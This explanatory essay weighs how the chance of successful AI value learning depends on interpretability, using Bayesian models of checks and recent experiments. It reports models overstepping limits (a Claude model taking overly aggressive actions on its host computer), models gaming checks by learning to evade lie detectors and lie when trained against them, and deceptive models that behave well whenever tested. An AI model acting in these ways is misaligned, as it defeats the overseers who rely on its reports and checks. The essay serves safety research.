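# How Much the Odds of Successful Value Learning Depend on Interpretability

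## What it would mean to check an AI's values by looking inside it

Value learning is the attempt to teach an AI human values through data, feedback or examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers rely on it because nobody knows how to write human values down in full. A trained model's learned values are whatever in the model determines which outcomes it acts to bring about, including anything its developers didn't intend. This definition doesn't require the model to have feelings or consciousness.

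Researchers' estimates of the chance that value learning will work for highly capable systems range from near zero to good. They disagree partly because they have different forecasts for interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained model represent and how they produce its behaviour. If interpretability matures in time, developers could inspect a model's values before relying on it, and retrain or discard the model if the values were bad. This inspection would give them verification, meaning evidence strong enough to justify relying on a model's values in situations where nobody has tested its behaviour.

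### Why good behaviour in training leaves the values open

Developers usually give a language model values by writing a document that describes how it should behave and then training it on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that a model could often draw several different lessons from such conversations. For example, a model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie may have acquired a preference for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. Li and colleagues gave two copies of a small model different background documents explaining the preference, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. One copy went on to favour cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

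An older experiment illustrates the same point in a setting simple enough to follow completely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end took the same moves and earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

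Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Even "go right" was a guess about the agent's goal. It might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of each level, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour one description over the other.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that found coins anywhere. But this fix works only if designers know which goals might be confused and can create a situation that separates them. That is easy with a coin, but with a highly capable AI, the situation that matters may be a real opportunity to take control of something important,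 which developers cannot provide as a training exercise.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for language models. The model acts as a dispatcher who chooses one of five ships for a trade route, from one of two motives. "Coin" means maximising profit, and "Charter" means following a fictional rulebook of seven clauses. The researchers first trained models on a large body of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, then on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same ship. In later cases where the motives led to different ships, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin model chose profit 92% of the time.

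Up to this point, the documents seem to have worked. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the worked examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposing motive. The Charter model now followed the Charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the Coin model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. In ordinary conversation, however, the Charter model with the altered examples seemed much like the one without them. Answers from both showed knowledge of the clauses and expressed a preference for rules over profit about equally often, so a developer who judged the models by talking to them would have passed both. The experiment is set in an invented world, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from what leading companies do in private.

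Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal what an agent values without further assumptions. They were considering a machine that tries to infer what a human wants from what the human does, but the argument applies to any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The behaviour, π, is a complete account of what the agent does in every situation. An observer who already knows π perfectly must still find a pair of *p* and *R* for which *p*(*R*) = π.

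But every reward function belongs to some such pair. If the planner *p* produces π whatever reward function it is given, then *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, a woman who misses her train each morning may want to catch it and plan badly, or want to miss it and plan well.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation does not help when they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) also has a counterpart (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that does for any reward function what *p* would do for the negative of that function. The two minus signs cancel, so a set of preferences and its exact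 opposite explain the same behaviour with programs of about the same length.

An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to break the tie. These are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what other people want, so the theorem is a weaker obstacle in practice than it appears, at least between humans. It is much less clear how far the same assumptions apply to a trained network.

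In the theorem, the observer also sees only behaviour. Researchers who study a neural network can also record every number in the computation that produces the behaviour. They still need assumptions, because somebody has to decide which part of the computation counts as the goal and which part as the means. But the computation provides evidence that no amount of watching behaviour could, and this evidence matters most if a model might deceive its developers. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares questioning a model about deceit to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, since the answer may be informative but nobody should depend on it.

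### The vocabulary of interpretability

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that define the arithmetic. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they vary with the input. A neuron is a single unit in one of the layers and has one activation at a time.

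Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to stand for several, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap a little, which does limited harm because most concepts are absent from most inputs. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing.

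A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the input concerns cats. These numbers define a direction, and a researcher can measure how far new activations point in that direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.665, which suggests that the input concerns cats, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores only 0.035.

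A simple probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. How well it works depends on the examples used to build it. If the network represents cats as pets and cats as a species in different directions, a probe built from stories about pets may miss the concept of cats as a species. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so a high score does not show that the model used the concept.

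Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for features without starting from a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can rebuild the originals. Ideally, each entry in the longer list stands for one concept. Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded, found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet this way. The labels people give these features can mislead. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no evident connection to religion.

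Steering means deliberately changing a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering can therefore give evidence that a feature causes a behaviour, which a probe alone cannot do.

Superposition is now in dispute. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output and reports two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons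 are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders. If these results hold up, researchers can study a network directly instead of through a second network that approximates it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that some mixed neurons remain.

### Four questions about a model's values

Suppose a developer has trained a model to hold some value, such as honesty, and wants to verify the result from the inside. There are four things to find out:

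1. Does the model represent the value at all?
2. Does that representation drive the model's choices?
3. Is the content of the representation what the developer intended?
4. Does nothing else drive the model's choices as well?

The dispatcher experiment shows that a model can represent a value without acting on it. The models represented the Charter, since they could recite it. In one variant, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning and let the model write out its reasoning before choosing. The model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship. A probe could have correctly found the Charter inside such a model, but this would have been of little use for predicting what the model would choose. To establish that a representation drives choices, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by strengthening or suppressing it and seeing whether the choices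 change.

Checking the content of a model's values is a separate problem. In another run, Baines and colleagues gave a Charter model worked examples that covered five of the seven clauses, leaving the other two to the background documents. The largest model learned the five fully but obeyed the other two only 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that had read no Charter documents. It had not quite learned the Charter as written. Features pose the same difficulty, because a label can name the right topic but give the wrong idea of a feature's role. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic blocked features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" in its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had been taking overly aggressive actions on the computer it ran on. The model became more aggressive, because those features had been part of what restrained it.

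The Charter model with 2% altered examples became sensitive to price, and its preference for the Charter fell sharply as obeying it grew more expensive. A test that used only small price differences would have understated how much profit affected the outcome.

Ruling out other drivers is the hardest of the four tasks. To check whether a model represents honesty, acts on it and has the right idea of it, a researcher can start with honesty and work outwards. The claim that no other motive is at work has no such starting point, because it covers everything in the model, including motives nobody has thought of. Probes cannot establish it, since they look only for concepts on the researcher's list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) says it is unclear how anyone might show that a model will never deliberately deceive, but suggests that a way to list all of the model's features would be a promising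 tool. Such a list would be a significant step towards saying that certain kinds of mechanism are absent. A complete list is a long way off by Amodei's estimate. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million features would be at most about 3% of the total.

The recent work on neurons makes the list look more attainable, but a list of parts may not be enough. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worries in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Nearly all are surely harmless, but a researcher needs a reason to skip them. The unexplained 2–4% also matters more here than it would in most sciences, because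 a rare motive could be there without changing the overall picture.

A complete inventory of what drives an AI's behavior may be unnecessary. It might be enough to rule out any driver strong enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a smaller task. But a search that finds no such driver is only as convincing as the evidence that it would have found one if it existed.

A crux is a claim that would substantially change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Here the conclusion is an estimate of the chance of success, meaning that people deploy a highly capable AI with values good enough that it causes no catastrophe. The possible crux is the forecast that researchers will be able to answer the four questions about such a system before they depend on it. The estimate depends heavily on this forecast for someone who thinks that training often produces bad values and that other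 tests will miss them. The forecast matters far less to someone who expects training to go well nearly every time, or who expects safety to come from something other than the model's values.

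## How a check on values changes the estimated chance of success

Three numbers determine how much a developer should trust a model that has passed a check on its values. The prior, *q*, is the chance that one training run yields acceptable values, before any check. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of models with bad values that the check flags. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of models with acceptable values that the check wrongly flags. The same calculation applies to any kind of check, but interpretability matters because looking inside a model might raise *d* for models that behave well whenever anyone tests them.

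### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models with *q* = 0.1, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. About 100 of them have acceptable values, and the check passes 90 of these and wrongly flags 10. The other 900 have bad values, and the check flags 810 and misses 90. So 180 models pass, and half of them have bad values. Passing the check raises the chance that a model has acceptable values from 10% to 50%.

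In general, a model has acceptable values and passes with probability *q*(1 − *f*), and it has bad values and passes with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The chance that a passing model has acceptable values is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(acceptable given a pass) = *q*(1 − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)]

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to work with in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In this form, the check simply multiplies the prior odds:

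odds after a pass = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)

The second factor is the strength of the check, which is how many times more likely an acceptable model is to pass than a bad one. In the example, the strength is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. The table keeps *f* at 0.1 and varies the other two numbers. Its last column gives the average number of training runs a developer would need to get one pass.

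| Prior (*q*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Strength of the check | Chance of acceptable values after a pass | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 90 | 91% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 90 | 8% | 92 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 94% | 1.2 |

The result depends mostly on how many bad models the check misses. Raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the misses to a tenth, which makes a pass ten times stronger as evidence of good values. The last two rows show that two people can agree completely about a tool and still disagree about a model that passes it. Someone with a prior of 0.9 can be fairly confident even after a check that misses half of all bad models, mostly because they were confident already. If their prior were 0.001, they should still expect bad values after a check that misses only 1%, and they would reach 50% only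 if it missed no more than about one bad model in 1,100.

Even 91% would be a poor basis for relying on a system that could cause a catastrophe. With a prior of 0.1, a developer would need a detection rate of about 99.9% to reach 99% confidence. False alarms reduce confidence less than missed detections do. If *f* rose from 0.1 to 0.5 in the third row, the chance of success after a pass would fall only from 91% to 85%, although the developer would reject half of its acceptable models.

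The formula is useful only to someone who knows *d*. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different when an evaluation's sensitivity (another name for the detection rate) is 60% than when it is 99%. Researchers can estimate *d* by testing the check on models deliberately given bad values, but the estimate may not carry over to bad values that arise by accident. For example, *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that lie detectors can do much worse on lying that comes from training than on prompted lying. With a prior of 0.1, a developer who believes *d* is 0.99 when it is really 0.5 will have 91% confidence in a model that passes, when the correct figure is 17%.

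### Retraining until a model passes

If a model fails, the developer can discard it and train another, repeating until one passes. Matt MacDermott considers this procedure in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). If the runs are independent with the same *q*, and the check has the same *d* and *f* each time, the formula applies unchanged to the model that finally passes. Retraining therefore makes the developer more likely to end up with a passing model, but doesn't make that model any more trustworthy.

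*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, supposes that a company might accept discarding several training runs that cost $10 billion each. At that price, the ten runs in the third row of the table would cost $100 billion. The 92 runs in the fourth row would cost over $900 billion, and the model that passed would still have bad values more than nine times out of ten.

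Suppose the developer can afford only three runs, with a prior of 0.1, and gives up if all three models fail. With *d* = 0.9, it has a 22% chance of ending up with an acceptable model, a 22% chance of a bad one that passed, and a 55% chance of no model. With *d* = 0.99, these become 24%, 2% and 73%. With so few runs, a better check hardly raises the chance of success and mostly replaces bad models with no model. This is a great improvement if the developer is willing to stop there and nobody else goes ahead with a worse model. A developer that used its last failed model anyway would lose nearly all of the benefit.

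The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful. A commenter on MacDermott's post objects that there is a decent chance that the problem is easy and many training methods will work, and a decent chance that it is hard and basically none will. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that 20% of runs yield acceptable values and a 50% chance that none do. The prior for a single run is then 10%, and a model that passes the check with *d* = 0.9 on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being acceptable. But a developer that retrains until something passes will eventually get a pass even if no run can yield acceptable values, in which case the passing model is certain to be bad. The developer's overall chance of getting an acceptable model is therefore only 35%. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance falls to 19%, because ten failures are evidence that no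 run will work.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the same point about real developers. Successive runs would probably look almost identical to an outsider, and even different training methods come from the same community of researchers, who share the same gaps in understanding, so each failure should lower the estimate of *q*. The reply concludes that a developer with a good check and many attempts should use the attempts mainly to find out which training methods to abandon, instead of trying methods from the same list until it gets lucky.

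### Selecting models with a check and training against it

So far the check has come after training. A developer could also penalise the model during training whenever the check flags it. MacDermott argues that this is likely to ruin the check, even though it looks like a more efficient way of doing the same thing.

MacDermott's example uses the numbers above, a 10% prior and a check that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of model. He adds the assumption that any bad model that fails the check has parameters very similar to those of a bad model that passes. Selecting models with the check gives a 50% chance of acceptable values, as before. If the developer trains against the check, MacDermott thinks the chance is probably about 10%, the same as with no check. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the penalty for failing the check, and the smallest change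 that reduces it makes a detectably bad model undetectably bad. MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the arithmetic.

He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French and gives the money to the first person who can. That person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to see it looks up the translation, so Bob learns almost nothing about whether the winner speaks French. In the formula, Bob's poster pushes his detection rate towards zero and the strength of his test towards 1, so a pass barely changes the odds.

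Cundy and Gleave tried this on language models in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They assembled about 65,000 examples in which an AI assistant could answer a question truthfully or deceptively. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They used 5% of the examples to build a lie detector from a model's activations, then used it to help score the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2, so a model that could evade the detector would score highest by lying.

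The results depended on how many lies the detector caught and how the model was trained. In one method, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can discover lies that score well. When the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, models trained this way deceived in over 85% of their answers. One model trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while another trained against a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time. The other method, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also reduced deception.

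So training against a detector doesn't always teach evasion, and MacDermott's claim that it is doomed is too strong as a general rule. But the experiment may have made evasion harder. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training, so the model could evade detection only by changing its words. It couldn't do so by changing how it represents a lie internally, which is the greater worry for interpretability. These detection rates are also for single answers, whereas *d* in the formula applies to whole models. Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a detector to keep a separate check out of training, to see whether the model has adapted to the detector.

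There is also a case for training on a check. The odds after a pass are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the check, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that training on a check can raise the prior odds by a larger factor than it weakens the check. In MacDermott's example, if training made the check useless but raised the prior from 10% to 50%, the odds after a pass would be the same as without that training. Such a rise might happen if a model's values settle early and then persist, because a check used early could push a weak model towards good values before it was able to fool anyone. Training on a badly chosen check could lower the prior instead. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes gives a dishonest model that never confesses an advantage over an honest model with small flaws.

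Researchers disagree about how to use interpretability. *Intentional design*, by the company Goodfire, sets out a plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Neel Nanda defends research in this direction in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, partly because he does not yet trust any lie detector enough to think there is a reliable check to protect. But he worries more about developers rebuilding a probe throughout training than about them training against one fixed probe. They can probably build a fresh probe after training against a fixed one, whereas repeated rebuilding may produce a model whose representations no probe can read.

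Selection can weaken a check too. Developers learn which training methods tend to produce a pass and use similar ones next time, so over many rounds they could drift towards methods that produce undetectable faults. MacDermott accepts this, but notes that in ordinary machine learning, selecting on a measure causes a much smaller problem than training on it directly. Verification therefore requires a good tool that developers have kept out of the training of the model they want to check.

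### Adding the forecast for interpretability

Nobody knows whether such a tool will exist in time, so an estimate of success has to average over both possibilities. Let *I* stand for the event that interpretability provides verification before people depend on highly capable AI. Then:

P(success) = P(*I*) × P(success given *I*) + P(not *I*) × P(success given not *I*)

The second term covers every way of succeeding without verification, including good luck in training and safeguards that work regardless of the model's values. The table shows the estimates of two invented forecasters, an optimist and a pessimist, before and after each adopts the other's forecast for interpretability and changes nothing else.

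| Forecaster | P(*I*) | Success given *I* | Success given not *I* | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Pessimist with the optimist's forecast | 80% | 20% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Optimist with the pessimist's forecast | 5% | 70% | 30% | 32% |

The optimist's and pessimist's estimates start 61 percentage points apart. The pessimist's rises by 15 points if they adopt the optimist's forecast for interpretability, and the optimist's falls by 30 points if they adopt the pessimist's. The difference in forecasts therefore explains a quarter to a half of the gap, depending on who changes their mind. The rest comes from their different views of how likely success would be if interpretability worked and if it didn't.

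An overall estimate of the chance of success always lies between the estimate if interpretability works and the estimate if it fails. If it fails, the optimist still sees a 30% chance of success by other means, while the pessimist sees only 0.1%. Their overall estimates can't fall below these figures, however doubtful they become about interpretability. The share of each estimate that currently depends on interpretability doesn't reveal this difference, because it is about 90% for both.

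An estimate therefore collapses only if the forecaster thinks both that interpretability will probably fail and that success without it is very unlikely. Anyone who expects training to go well, other tests to catch bad values, or other safeguards to hold will give a higher estimate even if interpretability fails. With a prior of 0.9, for instance, success without any check is already 90% likely, so perfect verification could add at most 10 percentage points. The forecast for interpretability also makes little difference, in percentage points, to someone who expects failure even with verification, perhaps because they think developers would ignore a bad result.

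The formula for a passed check also shows that the two forecasters mean very different tools when they say interpretability "succeeds". Suppose that the check is the only protection, that *f* is 0.1, and that developers can retrain as often as they like with independent runs. Each forecaster's prior is then their chance of success without verification, which is 0.3 for the optimist and 0.001 for the pessimist. The optimist needs a detection rate of about 83% to reach a 70% chance of success with interpretability, while the pessimist needs about 99.6% to reach even 20%.

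If both had the optimist's tool in mind, the pessimist's chance of success with interpretability would be about 0.5%. Adopting the 80% forecast would then leave the overall estimate below 0.5%, far short of 16%. Two people who want to know whether interpretability is their crux should therefore agree on a detection rate before they compare forecasts.

The 40-point difference between the optimist's conditional estimates, 70% and 30%, doesn't measure how much good interpretability would do. The optimist may give 70% partly because a world in which interpretability succeeds probably has more time or more careful developers, which would themselves improve the odds. A funder who paid for a breakthrough in a hurried, careless world might gain much less than 40 points.

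### Long chains of doubtful steps

Some very low estimates come from what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his main example, given in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives Trump a less than 2% chance of the nomination. After he had passed the first four stages, the same method gave him 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

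Multiplying probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. In the passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, without considering how winning the earlier ones would change it. People are also reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. *Multiple stage fallacy* infers from a market price of about 75% that Trump had roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the price.

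Forecasts about interpretability can also go wrong by treating related questions as independent. Verifying a model's values requires answering all four of the earlier questions. If each has an independent 50% chance of being answered, the chance of answering all four is 6%. But anyone who could rule out every unintended driver of a model's choices would very probably know how to answer the other three questions too. If that hardest question has a 50% chance of being answered, and each of the others has a 95% chance once it is, the chance of answering all four is 43%.

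A chain that starts with "interpretability has to work" also leaves out the chance of succeeding without it. Suppose someone gives interpretability a 20% chance of working, and expects success 90% of the time if it works and 80% if it doesn't. The chain gives an 18% chance of success, while the full formula gives 82%.

Optimists can make the opposite mistake with a list of alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that almost any outcome can look likely if you slightly overestimate the chance of each of many routes to it and then add up those chances. If ten fallback plans each have a 10% chance of working, the chances add up to 100%. But the chance that at least one works is about 65% if the plans are independent, and it may be as low as 10% if they all depend on the same condition.

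### What forecasters have published

No researcher appears to have published both of the conditional estimates that the formula needs, the chance of success if interpretability provides verification and the chance if it doesn't. The closest work is *Conditional Trees* (2024), in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) which future events would most change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. Several answers concerned interpretability, including major progress by 2027 in following how large systems reach decisions, and no real progress by 2040. But McCaslin and colleagues left the interpretability questions out of the main survey, in which participants gave conditional estimates.

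The survey did include a broader question, whether the world will still lack a highly capable AI with demonstrably acceptable values in 2070. The six experts who answered put the chance of this at 46% on average and said it would multiply their estimated risk of extinction by about 1.5. The superforecasters put the chance at 34% and said it would lower their estimated risk, to about 0.8 times the original. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of such an AI as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all. A question about interpretability could be misread in the same way, since slow progress in understanding models may go with slow progress in building them.

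The participants also found conditional forecasts hard. At first, many gave numbers that implied two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Someone estimating the odds of successful value learning could easily make the same mistake by putting success at 10%, interpretability at 50%, and success given interpretability at 40%. These estimates are inconsistent because the last two imply that success is at least 20% likely.

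Real disagreements may be harder to shift than the invented one. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions that would have an answer by 2030 was whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities such as avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Learning that interpretability had succeeded would cut the gap between the invented optimist and pessimist from 61 points to 50, and learning that it had failed would cut it to 30.

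The 2030 deadline may explain part of the contrast, because it excludes most of what the participants disagreed about. The two groups also cared about different evidence. The worried group's best questions tended to be about alignment (the effort to give AI acceptable goals) and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. News about interpretability would therefore probably change the worried group's estimates more than the sceptics', even if both groups believed it.

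## The case that interpretability will be able to check values in time

The hypothetical optimist in the last section gave interpretability an 80% chance of providing verification before people depend on highly capable AI. Amodei comes close to defending such a forecast in his April 2025 essay, where he bets strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Chris Olah, John Wentworth and Leo Gao give other reasons for hope, each of which depends on the tools doing something different.

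### A brain scan for AI

Amodei starts by arguing that behavioural evidence is weak. Training might unintentionally produce a model that can deceive people and is inclined to seek power, and such a model could behave well whenever anyone tested it. He concedes that in 2025 nobody had solid evidence of this outside somewhat artificial experiments, but he thinks that was partly because researchers couldn't look inside a model and see it deceiving people or seeking power. Behaviour has since become a poorer guide in at least one respect. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more.

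Amodei's long-term goal is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problem with further training and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI. He also compares the scan to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned. He therefore wants developers to be very hesitant to train on the results of a scan, and to avoid consulting it too often during one training run. This advice resembles MacDermott's, but it fits poorly with the medical comparison, because examining a tumour doesn't change how it looks.

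His confidence comes from the pace of recent work. Researchers had moved from single features to circuits, groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce Austin. A year earlier, nobody could trace such steps or identify millions of concepts inside a model.

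Amodei's bet puts interpretability in 2030 to 2035, five to ten years after his April 2025 essay, but he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability comes at least three years too late. He proposes to narrow the gap by putting more researchers on the problem and by restricting chip exports to China. He thinks the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. He also points out that partial progress helps. Someone could accept his bet and still give P(*I*) a low value, because *I* requires the tools to arrive before people depend on the AI.

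Anthropic also set a nearer target of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. "Most" could mean just over half, and if a check misses nearly half of all bad models, passing it does little to raise a low prior that a model's values are good. A tool could also find most of a model's problems and miss the one that leads to a catastrophe. Meeting the target would therefore make interpretability a useful diagnostic aid, but verifying values requires a much higher detection rate.

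It is also easier to use the scan to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. To show danger, researchers need to answer only the first two of the four questions about a bad motive: whether the model represents it, and whether it drives the model's choices. A clean result is evidence of safety only if they can answer the fourth question and rule out other motives. Amodei doubts that companies or countries would slow down as things stand, but he thinks compelling evidence of danger might make it just barely possible, and that interpretability is the likeliest source of such evidence. Even a tool that could never show that a model is safe might therefore raise the chance of success, because its evidence of danger could persuade people to wait.

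### A second try at training

Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his thinking, though Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation. Olah's main argument was that interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a second try at a golf shot. They can inspect a model before using it, and if it has learned a dangerous proxy, meaning a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training, they can discard it and train another. Olah wanted these audits to run throughout the development of more capable systems, and to be systematic enough that finding a fault didn't depend on luck.

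The argument assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. How much this matters depends on how many bad models are deceptive. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having acceptable values before it is checked, and that the check wrongly flags 10% of acceptable models. Suppose also that it catches 95% of the bad models that have simply learned a proxy but only 10% of those that try to deceive it. If 5% of bad models are deceivers, passing the check raises the chance that a model's values are acceptable to 52%. If half of them are, passing raises it only to 17%, and about 95% of the bad models that pass are deceivers, the kind people fear most.

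Developers who could answer only the first two questions would face a similar problem even without deception. They could confirm that a model represents honesty and that the representation affects its choices, but they would have to guess how much honesty weighs against everything else that influences those choices. The Charter model with 2% altered examples, for instance, might well have passed both tests for loyalty to the Charter.

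Olah had a reason to think the tools would keep up as models improved. Very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat larger ones are confusing, he thought because they lack the capacity to form the full concepts they need. Beyond that point, he had found that better models had clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which models would move towards concepts that were still clear but alien to people. He imagined the end product of interpretability as readable computer code, faithful to the network but perhaps as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system.

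On this view, interpretability should work until AI reaches about human level and then get harder, just as the stakes rise. If AI advanced gradually, there would still be time to use interpretability. Hubinger is more hopeful about the later stage because he suspects the expected decline comes from having an unaided human read the results. A person working with AI assistants might still understand models whose concepts no person could grasp alone, provided the assistants were trustworthy too.

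### Finding a model's own concept of human values

Wentworth's route is more ambitious, because it would let developers set a model's goal as well as inspect it. It begins with an argument from Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Knowing that something is a tree helps predict things far away from it, while knowing the exact position of each of its molecules does not. Any system that has to predict the world with limited computing power will therefore benefit from a concept of trees, and researchers find simple representations of trees in many different networks. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. A mind could also form a category like "a head or a thumb but no other body part", but it has little reason to.

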